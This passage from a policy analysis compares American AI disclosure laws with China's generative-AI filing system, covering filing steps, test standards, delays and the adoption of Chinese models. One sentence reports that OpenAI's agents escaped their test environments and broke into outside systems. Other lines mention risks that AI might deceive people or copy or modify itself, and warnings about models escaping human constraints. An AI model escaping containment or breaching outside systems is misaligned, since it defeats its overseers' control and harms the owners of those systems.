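Use of Chinese models was growing long before the outage. OpenRouter, a service through which programmers buy access to many companies' models, published a study with Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025, half a year before the government restricted any American model. The study found that Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025.

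A further rise in the summer of 2026 would therefore be evidence that the holds drove customers away only if it were faster than the rise in spring, started soon after June 12, and slowed or reversed once Fable 5 returned. Even then, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could also explain it, because good new models attract users whether or not a competitor is offline. Switching is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, where a programmer can change models by editing a line of code. A bank with a year-long contract would move much more slowly. OpenRouter's figures also count text processed, not money spent, which favours cheap models.

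Price better explains most of the growth. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and cost, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Axios reported in July that Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in one popular comparison of chatbots' answers.

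The Republican chairs of two House committees reached a similar conclusion in a report of November 20, 2026, according to the news site The Record. They said American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The chairs regard this as a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contracts. The reasons they give for the trend would apply equally if the government had never held back an American model.

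The holds may still have affected customers abroad in a way that usage figures for June and July would not show. The June 12 order was aimed at foreign nationals. A company in Germany or India that lost its AI supplier overnight because of a decision in Washington has a reason to prefer a model it can download and keep. Even after the model came back, that reason would influence the company's next contract, perhaps a year later.

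### Delays that developers chose

Developers themselves chose the longest release delays of 2026. In April, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too disruptive for existing safeguards and gave access to only a handful of organizations. It released a version for the public less than three months later, on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It spent some of that time building the safeguards.

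After its agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems over the summer, OpenAI paused training and cancelled the launch of a model. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, this and failed training runs set the company back by weeks to months. A training pause is the more harmful kind of delay because it directly postpones the next model. Three weeks without training set progress back 21 days, more than a 14-day test of a finished model.

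Both companies made these choices while facing the same Chinese competitors that critics of regulation worry about. That suggests they thought a delay of some weeks was acceptable, or at least less harmful than an accident. It is weaker evidence about delays that a government imposes, because a company can choose to wait when waiting does it the least harm, and Anthropic's selected partners could keep using the restricted model.

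Parrack goes further and argues that the United States could deliberately slow frontier research without falling behind, because its real advantage is in computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much total AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the American lab would work about 1.9 times as fast as its counterpart, roughly the square root of 3.5. If it stopped for 21 days, it would then need about 23 days at full speed to make up the lost time.

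The past gives some reason to doubt that figure. A lab that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival should pull ahead by almost eleven months every year. But Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023 and were six months behind in November, so something has kept the gap from growing. Chinese developers may be copying American models, or it may be easier to follow than to lead. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI takes over more of the research, but this has not yet shown up in the gap.

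Views also differ on whether an American slowdown would require a Chinese one. Abu Baker thinks that a one-month American slowdown would not risk the lead and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate for the first stage of a slowdown. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) insists on reciprocal Chinese restraint. They disagree about pausing development, which none of the disclosure laws requires.

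## The rules Chinese developers already face

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first get a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and officials test the chatbot before they issue one. People who estimate how much a delay would hurt the United States usually assume that Chinese developers can release a model as soon as they finish it, which is roughly true only abroad.

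The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this generally includes every chatbot and image generator open to the public, according to Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 ChinaTalk article that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers.

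### From finished model to filing number

A company has to file twice, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. One of these, the algorithm filing, comes from 2022 rules on recommendation systems, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this filing was largely a formality.

The generative AI filing is much harder. Guangzhou's official filing guide describes the process:

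1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and gets the filing form.
2. It assesses the model's safety itself, writes the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it finds problems, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, then submits again.
4. The provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and evaluates the model a second time.
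5. If the model passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. If it fails, the company has to file again.

The application includes the safety assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for staff who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also provide two kinds of test account, one with its moderation filters on and one with them off, so officials can see the model's unfiltered output.

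A company that only calls another company's filed model through an API must register its app with the local CAC office but does not have to submit a safety assessment. Whether the company files or registers, its live app must show users the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC's latest notice of completed filings.

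Officials can warn a provider that breaks the Interim Measures or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they do not meet Chinese requirements.

### What the tests look for

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks and recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

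| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Errors in sensitive uses, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |

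These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides what the other 870 or more questions cover. The group on socialist core values begins with incitement to subvert state power and also includes separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, the dangers that the American state laws address.

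At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. An earlier version of the rules, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires companies to sample at least 1,000 questions. A model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be acceptable for rude or inaccurate replies, but it would be far too many for instructions on making a pathogen.

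Under the 2024 document, a model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

Some compliance work starts before training. A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". A developer that ignored this limit until its model was finished might have to retrain it.

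TC260's 2024 document mentioned catastrophic risks. It told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, or be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in the general provisions, and the required assessment covered only later chapters, so companies did not have to report on it. The 2025 standard's requirements for training data, models and safety measures do not include the passage.

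Chinese developers helped shape these standards, as American companies helped shape the laws that cover them. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek are among the organizations that drafted the 2025 version. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that officials can fully enforce its stricter parts while companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

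### How long the filing takes

Beijing's average filing time has fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report on a city government press conference in February. Officials credited one-on-one guidance for companies. A commercial guide from Tech Jacks Solutions gives three to six months for a full filing and two to three for registering an app. The Beijing figure comes from the officials responsible for the improvement, and it may be lower partly because it leaves out the time companies spend preparing their documents.

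Even two months is about four times as long as the 14-day review some in the American industry sought, and it would use up a third of a six-month lead.

Developers probably do not wait this long for every new version. Under the 2025 standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, which suggests that companies do not send most updates back to officials. But some of the 133 may be new versions of older products, and the totals do not count those separately.

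The number of filings has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total for the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
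| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Each filing is for a service, and one company can have several. The services include phone assistants. Foreign companies go through the process too: AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* reports that Apple Intelligence completed its filing in July 2026.

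The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. Bit Wise reports that the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, about 45 percent of which had filed. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

### Registration or licence

Bit Wise contrasts two scholars who disagree about what to call this system. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies do not need a licence and only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that regulators treated registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

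Guangzhou's guide supports Sheehan, since a company gets its number only after passing two rounds of official testing. It cannot launch until it passes, which makes this an approval rule in practice, although one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again.

China's experience gives some support to American critics who fear that disclosure rules will turn into approval requirements. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 draft before issuing the final Interim Measures. Officials then gained much the same control through a filing requirement that, for recommendation algorithms, companies could meet after launch. The American state offices could not do this as easily because they cannot stop a release.

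### What falls outside the system

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model, let its engineers use it for a year and build a successor with its help without filing anything with the CAC.

It is unclear whether the rules cover services for business customers. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials sometimes require a filing for products meant only for companies.

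Releases abroad appear to be exempt, because the Interim Measures cover services to the mainland public. Bit Wise suggested that companies might launch overseas while waiting for a decision at home. They would then face the foreign country's rules, as DeepSeek did when Italy and South Korea acted against it.

The Interim Measures do not mention open weights. They regulate providing a service, and a developer that posts weights for others to run is not obviously doing that. A business that runs the downloaded model as a public chatbot in China is clearly a provider under the Measures. TC260's 2024 document also required a company building on someone else's foundation model to use one that had already been filed. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to use its open model therefore has a commercial reason to file it, even if publishing the weights does not require filing.

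Open weights let foreign users avoid the wait. Chinese open-source models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to an industry ministry official cited in Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems can fetch the same model many times, but the number suggests that the filing system has not kept Chinese models from spreading.

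The table compares the two systems for a developer large enough to owe full duties in California.

| | California's SB 53 | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Regular confidential risk summaries | No filing |
| Public launch at home | Report by release day, with no wait | Official testing, then a filing number |
| Main subject | Catastrophic risks | Political and other harmful content |
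| Regulator's access to the model | None | Test accounts, with and without filters |
| Possible penalty | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service |

China's system is therefore much stricter at public launch but less strict for models that only their developer uses.

### China's newer policies on safety

Chinese policy has started to focus more on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It proposes thresholds for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it is voluntary.

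China's government has so far regulated AI one application at a time. The law firm Han Kun traces the rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to services that imitate human companions in 2026. A general AI law might reach further. China's planning agency called for faster work on one in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. It repeated the call on November 3 and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, a report on the news site ifeng.

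If "whole life cycle" included training and internal use, such a law could close the largest gap in the filing system. The agency's statement does not specify which models the standards would cover or who would have to report what.

Also in November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The essay is a sign of what senior officials are willing to see in print, but it imposes no duty on developers.

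Enforcement in 2026 still focused on content. Merits & Tree reports that by July a national campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information.

### Two readings of the Chinese experience

Supporters of American disclosure laws can point out that Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones while officials tested their public services before launch. If they kept pace despite a two-month review, a report due on release day is unlikely to hold back American developers.

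That argument shows that developers can make fast progress under review, but review may still have held Chinese developers back. Nobody knows how well they would have done without it. They might have attracted more customers and had more money for computing power.

The waits may also have hurt Chinese developers less than similar waits would hurt an American company. Chinese developers can release abroad first, and the CAC can block foreign competitors in China that have not met its rules. An American developer that waits can lose customers to any competitor that does not. Chinese developers have also mostly been behind, so their experience is little evidence of how a delay would affect a country trying to protect a lead.

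Critics of disclosure laws can answer that the Chinese system imposes a different burden. Making a chatbot refuse certain political questions requires filters, labelled data and retraining, and the cost of that work is weak evidence of what it costs to assess and report catastrophic risks under SB 53. The comparison is more useful for judging the effect of waiting for approval, because a wait of a given length delays a finished product equally, whatever officials are testing.

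Critics also suspect that the Chinese government can relax its rules for companies it favours. Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. There is better evidence that officials help companies register than that they exempt them from the rules. At a July press conference reported in 北京发布's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026), Beijing city officials described four free "service stations" that check applications before submission. The city plans to let the stations register some AI products themselves, and to include the number of registrations in the stations' yearly evaluations. This would give staff a reason to approve applications, although the city also plans to check product quality.

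Outsiders could not easily detect favouritism in the full filing process, because the public list omits application dates and failed attempts. A company that waited two weeks looks the same on the list as one that waited six months. Officials also have the discretion to keep a company waiting without publishing a reason.

China's pre-launch checks are a good answer to one version of the competition argument, that American rules would burden developers whose Chinese rivals face no such checks. Sacks was right that China does not require the kind of testing Amodei proposes, but Chinese companies already wait longer to release a chatbot to the public at home than any American state law would require.

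China's experience gives much less support to an American approval rule. China's system does not cover research, internal use or, it appears, foreign releases, so a developer waiting for a filing number can keep working on its next model. China has no equivalent of a rule requiring American companies to get permission before using a model internally, so the growth of its industry is not evidence that such a rule would be harmless.
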